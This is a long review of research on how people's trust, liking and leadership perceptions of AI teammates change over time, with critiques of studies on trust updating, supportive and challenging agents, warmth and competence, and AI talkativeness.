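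Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat detectors were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than that of two earlier models. However, it needs some ratings from each person first, to estimate that person's starting totals and weights. Guo and Yang also distinguish three kinds of participant, Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers, which suggests that one set of weights wouldn't fit everyone.

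### Do people really update like this?

Love and colleagues showed 89 people a display of blue and orange pixels and asked them to estimate the proportions. Participants then saw a machine's estimate, answered again, and saw the correct figure. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the machine's estimate as a weight, where 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it completely.

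Most people took a weighted average of their own estimate and the machine's. For example, someone might move halfway towards the machine's estimate whether the two differed by two points or by six. This rule was the best fit for 63 of the 89 participants in the first phase and 50 in the last. The others seemed to doubt either themselves or the machine more when the disagreement was large. Many people's best-fitting rule changed between phases.

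This finding is compatible with Guo and Yang's account, because averaging describes how people combine two estimates on one occasion, while the Beta model describes how their opinion of the machine changes over many occasions. The weight that Love and colleagues' participants gave to the advice changed with experience. It was 0.57 while the machine was accurate, fell to 0.32 when the researchers made it less accurate, and recovered only to 0.46 when they restored its accuracy.

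The Beta model would predict an incomplete recovery, because it still counts the earlier bad advice. Practice might also explain it, as people's own first estimates had improved slightly by then. But their final answers were worse than in the first phase, so giving the machine's advice less weight was not a sensible response to their greater skill. Even in the first phase, they had relied on the machine too little. Their final answers were off by 1.58 percentage points on average, and copying the machine would have cut this to 0.75.

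Love and colleagues also suggest a different reason why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Someone who believes a machine is always close to the truth has to reconsider after one wild answer, but someone who believes it is erratic can see several good answers without changing their mind, since even an erratic machine is sometimes right. The impact of a failure would therefore depend on what the person already believes, whereas Guo and Yang give each person a fixed weight for failures.

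Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, found that people usually don't change their rating of an AI after learning whether it was right. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, they gave the same rating as before.

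On average, ratings moved about half as far as a Beta model with equal weights would predict. The ratings that did move went about 95% as far as predicted. People were more likely to change their rating when the outcome was very different from what they had expected. So a smooth curve of average trust may be the average of many individual curves that stay flat and occasionally jump.

Participants who never changed their ratings were no closer to the AI's real accuracy at the end of a task than at the start, while those who changed them had become more accurate. A flat rating therefore doesn't mean that the person had already judged the AI correctly. The person may have learned nothing, or their view may have changed too little for them to bother moving the slider, and Biswas and colleagues can't tell which.

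The pet-feeding study is harder to explain with the Beta model. If every uneventful day counts as one success, and the fourth week had four good days and three bad ones, each failure would need to weigh about 18 times as much as a success for trust to fall as low as 3.4. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but a weight of 3 would be far too small. Trust probably fell so far because the failures were so serious, and a simple count of successes and failures doesn't account for severity. It gives a late meal the same weight as the death of a cat.

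The order of successes and failures may also affect trust. In the Beta model, ten tasks with two failures produce the same final trust whether the failures came first or last. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) summarises experiments by Kahr and colleagues on repeated legal decisions, which found that trust depended on when the AI made errors, as well as on its accuracy and the type of explanation it gave. If an early error does lasting damage, counts of successes and failures are not enough to describe a person's trust.

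### Trust in a workplace agent

Laboratory participants usually learn after every trial whether the AI was right, but people at work often don't, and they can also stop using the AI. Qadri and colleagues studied an AI agent that ran for five months at a large technology company and produced more than 11,000 responses. They interviewed 17 people who had used it for between a week and five months. Each person was interviewed only once, so the study has no trust scores over time, but the interviews help to explain why trust can stop changing.

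One participant learned early on "not to trust it" and began to ignore the agent. A person who ignores an agent no longer sees its successes, so even a much better version may not regain their trust. The laboratory studies largely rule out this situation. In the pet-feeding study, people who trusted the robot checked less, so they had less chance to discover a fault. In both cases, trust affects how much evidence people get, and that evidence in turn affects their trust.

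Other teams gave the agent a chance to recover from its mistakes. One treated it like a new hire, giving it low-stakes tasks in the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct it. Several participants, including one who complained that the agent "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," thought it should have started this way everywhere and gained more freedom as it proved itself.

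Many of its mistakes were also hard to count as failures at the task. It shared a link to an unfinished poster before the poster's author was ready to show it, and it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. It was sometimes very good, and one participant credited it with finding a bug by a route no human would have tried. Participants found this combination confusing, because people who are excellent at debugging are not usually so bad at office manners. The Beta model would need a separate count for each kind of work to describe trust in such an agent.

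People were also more forgiving of the agent's early failures when they saw it as their team's own experiment than when they felt that someone had imposed it on them. In the terms of the Beta model, resentment increases the weight of a failure. Qadri and colleagues deliberately recruited people with both positive and negative attitudes, so their interviews can't show which reaction was more common.

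Trust can also grow when people know that an AI makes mistakes. De Jong describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system over time despite recognising its imperfections. Their trust depended on the system's performance, transparency and consistency, and on their own values. Known weaknesses are easier to manage than unpredictable ones because experienced planners can learn when to step in.

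### When to expect a rise, a fall or a plateau

People's starting expectations are the best first guide to whether their trust will rise or fall, but they only help when considered together with the AI's record. Trust rose most clearly among people who began with moderate or low trust and then saw the system work. Trust that starts high can't rise much further and can fall a lot. But high initial trust isn't always excessive. Schmutz and colleagues mention a chess experiment in which people trusted an AI's suggestions more than a human's, and chess programs deserve that greater trust. The research behind their review dates from 2024 or earlier, and trust that was too high for the AI systems of that time may be too low for current ones.

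The form of the AI seems to matter mainly because it affects these expectations. Trust in Navel started lower than trust in a human and then grew, which fits Glikson and Woolley's pattern for robots. But a short video changed initial trust in the pet feeder by three points, though both videos showed the same robot. Form also doesn't explain why trust rose in Alice and fell in the synthetic pilot, since neither had a body and hidden experimenters played both. A more obvious difference is that experimenters staged failures and a cyber-attack in only one of the two studies. The review *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) likewise notes that humanlike features make a good first impression that often doesn't last.

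Trust falls most reliably when people see an AI teammate make an error, especially one that is serious or contradicts what they believed. Errors that users don't see don't lower trust, so it may keep rising even while a system does badly. Better feedback would therefore lower trust in some systems and raise it in others. An apology may help after an error, but the AI also has to perform well afterwards, while people are still paying attention.

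A plateau in trust is harder to interpret. It may mean that people have formed a stable and accurate opinion, have stopped checking, or keep giving the same answer out of habit. One way to find out is to change the AI's reliability and see whether trust changes too, as Love and colleagues did. Their participants noticed within 20 trials that the advice had become worse, but they could see the correct answer every time.

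## Do helpfulness, liking and views of the team move together?

As well as deciding how much to trust an AI teammate, people judge how useful it is, how friendly it seems and how well the team works with it. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, followed student teams for five weeks and found that these opinions changed at different speeds. Teams' opinions of their own collaboration improved more when they worked with the agent that students found less helpful.

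### A classroom study over five weeks

The data cover 48 students in 17 teams, all from an undergraduate education course at an American university. Each week, the teams spent about ten minutes working on a problem over text chat. Each team had an AI teammate called Alex Ivy, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nine teams were randomly assigned a challenging version of Alex, and eight were assigned a supportive one.

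The challenging agent asked what-if questions when a team agreed too quickly, and it raised the interests of people nobody had mentioned. It was not allowed to lecture or give final answers. The supportive agent invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions the others had overlooked. It was not allowed to propose solutions or evaluate ideas.

Alex spoke without waiting for a question. A separate program, the "action manager", monitored the chat for conditions such as fast agreement or a member falling silent. It determined when Alex should speak and sent Alex the condition that had occurred. The platform limited Alex to roughly 30% of the turns so that it would not crowd out the students. Alex kept the same role every week but had no memory of individual students.

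In the first session, the rules about when to speak were part of Alex's written instructions. In response to the course instructor's feedback, the researchers moved those rules into a new program, the action manager, for the second session and slightly relaxed the restrictions on both roles. The main analysis covers sessions 1, 2, 4 and 5 because a technical fault spoiled session 3 and session 6 used a much longer task prompt.

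After each session, the students answered a questionnaire and recorded a spoken reflection. Nixon and colleagues also counted different kinds of words in the chat and the reflections. To test the differences between the roles, they shuffled the labels "challenging" and "supportive" among the 17 teams 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled labels gave a difference as large as the real one. The differences below are in standard deviations.

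| | Supportive agent compared with challenging agent | Size | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social language in replies to Alex | more, from session 1 on | 0.81 | 0.095 |
| Helpfulness of Alex | lower in every session | 1.57 | below 0.001 |
| Team's own collaboration | began lower, ended higher | 1.30 | 0.015 |
| Positive-emotion words in reflections | began lower, ended higher | not stated | 0.017 |

The difference in language appeared immediately and did not grow, which suggests that students adapted to the agent's manner without first getting used to it. But the evidence is marginal, since the data are compatible with anything from a very large difference to a small one in the opposite direction.

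An agent can also use social language without being liked. Students agreed less and used fewer social words and exclamation marks in their replies to Alex than in their replies to each other. Some described the supportive agent as an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", perhaps partly because it used about one exclamation mark for every 16 words.

The helpfulness gap is much clearer. Even so, students who worked with the supportive agent used words such as "teammate" more often in their reflections (P = 0.020). These mentions may have been critical, since counting words doesn't separate praise from criticism. Still, people can talk about an AI as a teammate without thinking it is useful.

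Helpfulness ratings rose and fell with how much Alex said in each session (P = 0.0005). The students' trust in AI before the study did not predict how helpful they found Alex, or how their ratings changed. Once the analysis took Alex's current behaviour into account, there was no sign that earlier impressions carried over. Nixon and colleagues conclude that the students continually adjusted their opinion of Alex.

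"Recalibrated" is too strong a word for this, because the number of words a system produces doesn't measure how well it performs. Students may have rated Alex higher because it had better ideas in those sessions, or because they noticed it more, just as a talkative member can come across as a leader. The revision after session 1 makes it harder to tell which. If the revision made Alex both more talkative and more useful, ratings would rise with the amount of talk even if students cared only about the content. With 48 students, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of prior trust.

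### Slow support or a common enemy?

The students rated their collaboration by answering whether the team had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive agent started below the others on this measure and finished above them. If the study had ended after one session, the supportive agent would have appeared worse for both helpfulness and collaboration.

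One explanation is that the support worked, but slowly. Groups settle early on who speaks and whose ideas count, and these habits reinforce themselves. Psychological safety builds gradually, as people speak up and find that others welcome it. If an agent keeps drawing in quiet members, its effect might take weeks to appear, and students might not credit the agent for it.

Alternatively, the students may have bonded over a teammate they found useless. Nixon and colleagues take this possibility seriously because teams that rated Alex as less helpful improved more (r = 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect relation). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because teams with the supportive agent rated it lower and also improved more. The two measures would therefore be related across the 17 teams even if nobody bonded over anything. Based on a rough calculation from the published effect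 sizes, the difference between the roles alone would produce a correlation of a little under 0.4. The rest could be chance in a sample this small.

A better test would compare only the teams that had the supportive agent. If bonding explains the improvement, it should be largest in the teams that found the agent least helpful. If slow support explains it, it should be largest where the agent did most to bring quiet members into the conversation. Eight teams are too few to settle this, but a larger study could. A study could also remove the agent at the end. Habits the team had learned from it should last, while a bond based on shared irritation with the agent should weaken.

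The crossover compares one agent with another, and no team worked without an AI. The supportive agent's teams could therefore have overtaken the others partly because a teammate who questions every agreement becomes tiring.

The revision of the agents could also have contributed. Nixon and colleagues argue that it doesn't bias the comparison, because they changed both roles in the same way at the same time, but the same change could have affected the two roles differently. The supportive agent had tighter limits on what it could say about the task, so its teams may have had more to gain when the researchers loosened those limits. If so, one would expect those teams to start behind and then catch up. Repeating the analysis without session 1 would show how much of the crossover depends on that session.

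The strength of the evidence for the crossover is also uncertain. The crossover appeared in one of the questionnaire's five indices, and correcting for five tests in the usual way would raise the P value from 0.015 to about 0.08. The similar pattern in the spoken reflections makes a fluke less likely, but the result for a third measure, agreement between students in the chat, did not hold up when the researchers scored it with a validated word list. The collaboration index also had modest internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.64), meaning that answers to its three questions were not very closely related. Nixon and colleagues noticed these patterns and tested them in the same data, and call the tests robustness checks rather than confirmation.

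Even if the crossover is real, it concerns only what the students thought of their collaboration. Nixon and colleagues report no score for the teams' solutions, so the study doesn't show which agent's teams did better work. Unlike the spacecraft experiment, the classroom study found a split between students' judgements of the agent and of the team, and either judgement could be a poor indicator of the team's results.

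### Warmth and competence

Psychologists have long found that people judge each other mainly on competence, which covers abilities such as intelligence and skill, and warmth, which covers intentions such as friendliness and sincerity. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), a study of people working with groups of robots, summarises why the two judgements can differ. People infer competence from how well someone does a task, and warmth from behaviour such as helping or putting others first, which they can judge without knowing the result.

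Ratings of the robot in the Delft block-building study separated in this way after its mistake.

Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, applied the two dimensions to AI teammates. They first asked 536 people to watch a video of one of eight AI systems, some real and some from films, and to imagine it joining a team they knew. The viewers rated it from 1 to 5 on each dimension. Four of the eight show how different the profiles can be:

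| | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Watson (question-answering system) | 4.38 | 3.11 |
| Vero (virtual agent with good manners) | 4.07 | 3.68 |
| Rove (virtual agent with bad manners) | 3.95 | 3.04 |
| Pepper (social robot) | 3.05 | 3.64 |

Vero and Rove looked very similar, but Rove explained that one of its movements meant the conversation wasn't worth its computing power. This rudeness made people rate Rove as much less warm but only slightly less competent.

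In a second study, 185 people worked in teams of two or three on problem-solving and creative tasks over Zoom. Vero joined them halfway through, with a hidden experimenter speaking its lines. Some teams heard only remarks about the task, some only remarks about teamwork, and others both. Task remarks raised Vero's competence rating from 3.50 to 4.14, and teamwork remarks raised its warmth rating from 2.75 to 3.01. Task remarks made no clear difference to warmth, nor did teamwork remarks to competence.

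This helps to explain the classroom result. The supportive Alex talked about teamwork but could not discuss solutions, so students had little evidence that it was good at the task. Their low ratings may have fairly described its contribution rather than reflected a prejudice against friendly machines. An AI can also offer both social support and help with the task. When Vero used both scripts, its average ratings were slightly higher on each dimension than with either script alone.

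Harris-Watson and colleagues then asked how warmth and competence relate to "receptivity", how open a team is to a newcomer. They split receptivity into the team's readiness to change how it works, its recognition of the newcomer's expertise, and its acceptance of the newcomer as a valuable member. The table shows how strongly warmth and competence each relate to these three kinds of receptivity when the other is held constant. A value of 0.5 means a person who is one standard deviation higher on warmth or competence tends to be half a standard deviation higher on that kind of receptivity.

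| | Warmth, videos | Competence, videos | Warmth, real teams | Competence, real teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how the team works | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Recognising expertise | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Accepting it as a member | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

In the real teams, warmth had no measurable relation to whether people recognised Vero's expertise, but it mattered about as much as competence for their readiness to change how they worked. Accepting Vero as a member predicted whether people wanted to go on working in the team, while recognising its expertise did not.

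Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that people may prefer a "competent jerk" to a "lovable fool" when the teammate is an AI, although the reverse usually holds among humans. The 0.61 in the last row is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because two of the three questions behind the acceptance score in the real teams were close to being questions about competence. One asked how confident people were in the teammate's ability to complete tasks, and the other asked how far it had helped the team achieve its goals, so competence was bound to predict the answers. The video study asked more generally whether the AI would be a good teammate and enjoyable to work with, and there warmth came much closer to competence as a predictor of acceptance.

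People also gave all these ratings in the same questionnaire after the work was over, so someone who had enjoyed the session might have rated Vero higher on everything.

In other experiments, warmth mattered more. In McKee, Bai and Fiske's *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022), 501 people played a coin-collecting game with AI partners. They preferred partners they saw as warm, but did not prefer those they saw as competent. *The impact of competence and warmth on reactions to human and AI* (2025) reports that people responded to both warmth and competence in workplace interactions, but warmth mattered more. In Samson and Zaleśkiewicz's *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, 400 Americans played a trust game with human and AI partners. They trusted the AI partners less, especially those low in warmth.

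These findings don't necessarily conflict with those about Vero. In the coin game, a partner could gain by taking coins at the player's expense, so the player had good reason to care about its intentions. Vero's teammates had no reason to worry that it was working against them. It makes sense for people to give more weight to warmth when a teammate could exploit them, and to competence when everyone wants the same thing and the problem is hard.

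Nixon and colleagues say that people commonly see AI teammates as competent but cold, and that the supportive Alex reversed this pattern. Vero's ratings fit the common pattern, with competence well above warmth. But in *Warmth and Competence in Human-AI Agent Interactions*, one of the works Nixon and colleagues cite for the pattern, Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2025) found that people saw AI agents as equally warm and competent, and rated humans higher on both. It is also uncertain whether Alex reversed the pattern, because students rated its helpfulness but not its warmth. Nixon and colleagues inferred the rest from the words students used.

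"Helpful" is ambiguous here. Harris-Watson and colleagues include helpfulness and trustworthiness in their definition of warmth because both can describe what someone intends. As a measure of what a teammate contributed, though, helpfulness is closer to competence. A student could say both that the supportive Alex was trying to help and that it didn't help.

### Supportive and contrarian personas

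Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, compared similar roles in a much larger experiment that also had human-only teams. The 905 participants worked online in groups of three, some of which included one or two AI agents with a supportive or contrarian persona. The supportive agents encouraged people and looked for consensus, while the contrarian ones questioned assumptions and disagreed. Both kinds could contribute to the task and wrote messages of about the same length, so neither had the supportive Alex's disadvantage.

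The researchers did not tell participants that any of their teammates might be an AI, and participants correctly identified only 31% of the AI agents. Most people took a machine for a person, which is roughly the opposite of a Wizard of Oz study, so reactions to the word "AI" can't explain much of the results.

Each person did a task alone, then discussed it with the group in a ten-minute text chat, then did it alone again. The task was to rank equipment for surviving a crash in a frozen wilderness, to decide what a self-driving car should do in a deadly dilemma, or to invent a film plot. Participants rated the team's psychological safety and their satisfaction with the teamwork. Two raters who did not know which groups contained an AI graded the quality of the discussions.

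The table compares groups of two humans and one AI with human-only groups. The differences are in standard deviations, and the P values are corrected for the number of tests.

| | Contrarian AI | Supportive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 0.67 lower (P = 0.003) | no significant difference |
| Satisfaction with the teamwork | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Discussion quality, graded by outsiders | 0.86 lower (P = 0.001) | 0.59 higher (P = 0.012) |
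| Individual improvement, survival task | 0.85 higher (P < 0.001) | no significant difference |

People who worked with a contrarian AI felt less safe speaking up, and outside raters thought their discussions were worse. Yet they improved more on the survival ranking, where the researchers could compare each person's answer with an expert's. Unlike in the classroom study, then, worse judgements accompanied a better measured result. But that result was for individuals, not the team, and there was no such gain in the other two tasks.

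Disagreement often seems to make people in human groups think, even though it is unpleasant, but the other results don't fit this explanation well. Two supportive AIs produced a significant gain over human-only groups, while two contrarian ones did not. The survival exercise is also decades old, so the expert's answer may well have been in a language model's training data. Some participants could have improved because an AI teammate drew on that answer, whatever the teammate's tone.

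The two studies also differ on how soon support helps. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, discussions with a supportive AI were better within ten minutes, while the classroom teams with the supportive Alex started out behind. An AI that encourages people and also contributes ideas is a different teammate from one that may only encourage. The graders also read the whole discussion from outside, whereas the students rated a conversation they had just been part of, so there is no particular reason to expect the two to agree.

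### What an overall satisfaction score hides

Yan and colleagues found no reliable effect of either persona on satisfaction. Satisfaction was about 0.4 standard deviations lower with a contrarian AI, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If they had measured only satisfaction, they would have missed the loss of psychological safety, the changes in the quality of discussion and the gain on the survival task.

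The questionnaire helps to explain why, because the analysis combined its 11 items on enjoyment, motivation, shared knowledge, creativity and the quality of the work into one score. A contrarian teammate might make the work less enjoyable but more useful, and these effects would partly cancel out in the combined score. The average answer to every item was also above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left little room for a good teammate to raise it.

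Viewers of the AI videos thought Rove was much more capable than Pepper, and Pepper much warmer than Rove. Averaging each system's warmth and competence cancels out these differences. Rove scores about 3.5 and Pepper about 3.3, so they look like similarly mediocre teammates, even though they need different improvements. Rove's designers should work on its manners, while Pepper's should give it useful tasks.

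Averages over time raise the same problem. The supportive Alex's rating for helpfulness stayed below the challenging agent's, while its rating for quality of collaboration overtook the challenging agent's. If a score combining the two rose modestly, a teacher could not tell whether the students had come to value the agent or had learned to manage without it. To find out, the teacher would have to ask about the agent and the team separately after every session, and also grade the work.

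## What makes people see an AI teammate as a leader?

Calling an AI teammate a "leader" can mean that it looks like one to the people it works with, that it has formal authority over them, or that it improves their team's results. Any of these can occur without the others. A chatbot that dominates a group chat may look like the leader even if nobody put it in charge and the group would have made the same decision without it. Software that assigns warehouse shifts has authority over the staff, who may never think of it as leading them. An AI may also keep a project from failing by asking a good question that everyone later forgets.

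Perceived leadership covers only how a teammate comes across. Research on human groups suggests that people seem like leaders when they talk a lot and when their group succeeds. Both findings could matter for AI, since a language model can always generate more text and an AI teammate often works on tasks where everyone can see the score.

### Talking and leading

According to the "babble hypothesis", a group comes to see someone as its leader because of how much they speak, regardless of the quality of what they say. In *Testing the babble hypothesis*, MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid the faults of earlier tests, some of which had restricted what people could say or find out. They recorded 256 students in 33 groups playing a military or business simulation. Each group had ten minutes to plan and an hour to play, and one randomly chosen member operated the game. After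 each phase, each student named one to five people they thought had emerged as leaders.

Students who spoke more received more leader nominations, even after MacLaren and colleagues accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. Nominations from the planning phase couldn't have been credit for a good result, because the groups hadn't started playing.

What people say may still matter. MacLaren, interviewed in Dolan's *People who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* (2021), asks whether speaking time matters in itself or only because it accompanies more important behaviour. Someone who opens a meeting, sums up the discussion and hands out the tasks will talk a lot, and will have earned their nominations as leader. But MacLaren also warns, in *Speaking Time and Leadership* (2021), that enough talk can create an impression of good leadership even if it is ineffective or counterproductive.

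LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) describes a later experiment in which 198 students, in 38 teams, climbed a simulated Mount Everest over Zoom. Each student had information that the others needed, so everyone had a reason to speak. Again, those who spoke more emerged as leaders. But the researchers randomly assigned the students' roles, not how much they spoke, so students who were good at the task may have both talked more and led more.

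A stricter test would make some members talk more without giving them anything more to say. This is hard to do with people, but a designer can do it with an AI by changing a setting.

The two studies differ on gender. In MacLaren and colleagues' groups, men received about one extra vote on average just for being men, while the Everest teams showed no significant gender difference. If gender can affect votes this much, an AI teammate may well lose a vote for being a machine.

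### AI teammates that talk too much

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, which Nixon, Choi and colleagues released in July 2026, examined an AI that talked more than anyone else. Students in 33 groups had 18 minutes to decide by text chat whether to send rescuers up a mountain for a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and "Clever Lamarr", a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that played a fellow student.

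SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes a study in which the AI participated most in all 16 of its groups. The researchers used software that compares the meaning of each message with earlier ones to score how much people picked up on each other's ideas and how much new information they added. The AI's messages contained less new information and less substance than the students' messages, but were taken up about as much.

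The students in these groups responded less to others and had less effect on the conversation than students in human-only groups. They also felt less that they belonged, although that difference was only borderline significant after correction for multiple tests.

| | Students with an AI teammate | Students in human-only groups |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness to others | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Response from others | 0.068 | 0.099 |
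| Sense of belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The two kinds of group differed from the start. The gap between them didn't change around midway through, when the researchers revealed that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

Students in the AI groups had only one other student to talk to, while those in the human-only groups had two. This difference could explain some of why both conversation scores were about a third lower in the AI groups. It less easily explains why each student also participated less, because two people would normally each have to say more to fill the same time. Adding pairs of students without an AI, and groups of three students with an AI, would separate the effect of the AI from that of group size.

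It is also unclear whether the amount of talk was to blame. Students felt less valued in groups where the AI took up more of the conversation (r = −0.52), but with only 16 groups, the true relation could be anywhere from almost none to very strong. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that the researchers never varied how dominant the AI was. The AI may have talked more because it was filling the silence in groups that were already going badly. Graffius also notes that the study had no strong measure of decision quality, so the groups with an AI may have decided just as well.

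The study did not establish that students saw the AI as their leader. They had a weaker sense that everyone shared voice and influence equally, which suggests they noticed the AI dominating. But people can notice someone dominating a conversation without seeing that person as the leader.

An earlier experiment from the same research group gives a better idea of what such an AI says in team discussions. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 human-only teams with 37 teams that each had two students and a GPT-4 agent. The teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a frozen wilderness.

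The agent's instructions called for short messages, but its messages were about three times as long as the students', and it repeated itself. It also sounded like a leader. On a measure of language that conveys status, it averaged 76, compared with 47 for its human teammates and 40 for students in human-only teams. It said "we" more than twice as often as its teammates and "I" less than a quarter as often. It proposed strategies, set priorities and kept asking for agreement, and in many teams the students answered with little more than a yes.

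The agent handled social cues less well. When a student ended one discussion with the word "fire", meaning the team had done brilliantly, the agent took it literally and explained that fire can't burn on the moon.

Choi and colleagues observed that once students realised which teammate was the AI, they increasingly treated it as a "secretary", asking it to repeat the list or put the items in order. But they also asked it to confirm their judgements and tended to defer to its decisions. A teammate that settles disputed questions has a lot of influence, even though the others may not think of it as the leader.

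Choi and colleagues report only the language, not who the students thought had led. In the spacecraft experiment, which did measure leadership, Alice talked more than her human teammates but at first received lower leadership ratings than a human in the same position. This counts against a simple version of the babble hypothesis for AI. But students in the five-week classroom study found their AI teammate more helpful in the sessions where it said more, so talking more may improve some opinions of an AI without making it look like a leader.

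If talking more does make an AI look like a leader, that judgement is even less justified than the same judgement about a person. Michael Johnson, one of the researchers on the Everest study, notes in the LSU article that speaking time is associated with measures of intelligence, although it may reflect dominance instead. How much a person talks may therefore be weak evidence of ability. But an AI talks as much as its designers let it. If Nixon and colleagues had raised the limit on their agent's turns, it would have said more without being more capable.

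### Credit for good results

People also infer how well a leader led from the team's results. If a team wins, its members may remember clear direction and good communication, and if it loses, they may remember confusion, even if everyone behaved the same way. *Attribution of the "causes" of performance* (Staw, 1974) proposed this as an alternative interpretation of studies that look at groups at a single point in time. People may describe a group as well run because they know it performed well, whereas researchers had assumed that being well run made it perform better. In an experiment Staw published the next year, groups received random feedback, and those told they had done well described their teamwork more favourably.

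In 1978, Robert Lord and colleagues used a similar idea to study leadership. They gave people different information about how well a group had performed and asked them to rate the leader they had seen on video. *An Examination of the Influence of Implicit Theories* (Martinko, Randolph-Seng and colleagues, 2018) used nine versions of this information, which described the leader's performance as low, average or high and the followers' performance as low, average or high. Everyone watched the same video, but what they had been told affected their ratings.

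This information accounted for only about 10% of the variation in ratings, even when combined with the viewers' own ideas about leadership and their usual ways of explaining success. The leader did exactly the same thing for every viewer, so the other 90% must also come from the viewers or from chance.

The "romance of leadership" is James Meindl's term for people's tendency to overestimate how much leaders matter. In *The Romance Lives On*, Bligh and Schyns describe three experiments by Meindl and colleagues in which people read about an organisation's results. When the results were extremely good or bad, people were more likely to attribute them to the leader than to equally likely causes, such as the employees or outside events.

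In 1987, Meindl and Sanford Ehrlich reported a related finding, that business students thought more highly of a company's performance if they read that its leadership was responsible. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues, in *The Romance of Leadership*, tried to replicate this in four studies and found no support for it. This failure doesn't undermine the experiments with false or random feedback, which tested whether good results make a leader look better, rather than whether a leader's involvement makes results look better.

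It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a small team with an AI, because most participants were judging a stranger in a video or a company on paper. Bligh and Schyns suggest that people who work closely with a leader may be more realistic about what that leader can control, but say that nobody had tested this. People might also divide credit differently when one teammate is a machine, for example by taking credit for successes and blaming the AI for failures.

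Random feedback would be a good way to test whether people credit an AI with leadership as they would a human. Researchers could have teams with an AI and human-only teams rank survival items, a task in which members can't easily tell how well they have done. They would tell a random half of each kind of team that it had scored well and the other half that it had scored badly, then ask who had led. If being told they had scored well raised the AI's leadership rating as much as it raised a human's in the same role, people would be treating the two alike. The method wouldn't work in the spacecraft task, because the pilots can see when they hit a ring.

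Until someone does this, leadership ratings are easier to interpret if members give them before they learn the result. Otherwise, members of a successful team may rate the AI highly as a leader just because they know the team scored well.

### When the AI is in charge

So far, the AI has been an ordinary member that might emerge as a leader, but an organisation can also appoint an AI to lead. MacLaren notes in Dolan's article that research on speaking time has produced less consistent results in groups where people already hold formal positions, so findings about who emerges as a leader may not apply to appointed leaders.

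Gordon (2026), in *Understanding the Nuances of How Followers Perceive AI Leadership*, asked people to judge appointed leaders in two experiments, with 281 and 420 participants. Participants read about a workplace led by a human, an AI or a human working with AI. Only some of the leaders explained how they had reached their decisions. Each participant judged the leader in two kinds of situation, one that called for setting goals and coordinating tasks ("initiating structure") and one that called for supporting people and showing concern for them ("consideration").

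AI leaders seemed more effective when organising tasks, and human leaders when people needed support. Ratings of the human-AI combination varied less between the two situations. Participants were generally more satisfied with human leaders than with AI leaders. Explaining decisions increased trust and satisfaction for every kind of leader.

In the first experiment, each leader's description included characteristics that matched its type, so participants could have been responding to those characteristics as much as to the fact that the leader was an AI. Gordon removed them in the second experiment, and participants then relied more on whether the leader explained its decisions. This result is useful to designers because they can make an AI explain itself. However, the participants never worked for any of these leaders, and people who have seen a month of an AI's good and bad decisions may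 care less about its explanations.

An AI can also have control over a team's work without a formal title. *Examining the Impact of Varying Levels of AI Teammate Influence* (Flathmann et al., 2023) varied how much influence an AI teammate had over resources the team shared. People's own performance could stop improving when the AI's influence grew over time, and could improve when it shrank. A highly influential AI also made the work feel more mentally demanding.

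The obvious explanation is that people learn by doing, and an AI that takes over leaves them less to do. People may instead have performed better only because they had a larger share of the resources. Giving everyone the same share in a final round would help show which explanation is right, because any skills people had learned should still raise their scores.

These effects did not consistently change whether people accepted the AI. People accepted it if it used its influence to help them with their own goals, so an AI could hold its teammates back and still be accepted.

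### Measuring a leader's effect

None of these ratings measures whether a leader makes a team better. Measuring that requires observing the same leader with different teams. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) did this in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* by randomly assigning each of 249 human leaders to six groups of three human followers.

The groups solved puzzles such as working out why a machine had broken down. Each person had some clues that nobody else had, and followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the information and give the final answer. All the leaders therefore had the same formal authority but differed in how well they used it.

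Suppose one leader's six groups all score well. One group might have had excellent followers, but a leader is unlikely to be that lucky six times in a row, because the followers are assigned at random. The leader's average score therefore estimates their total contribution. That includes "hard skills", such as solving puzzles alone or typing quickly, which the researchers had tested beforehand. To isolate leadership, they predicted each group's score from those skills and calculated

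leader's contribution = average of (group's actual score − predicted score)

If a leader's groups average 62 points and the prediction was 55, the leader has added 7 points beyond what those skills explain. With only six groups, some of the 7 points will be luck. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that separates real differences between leaders from chance variation between groups.

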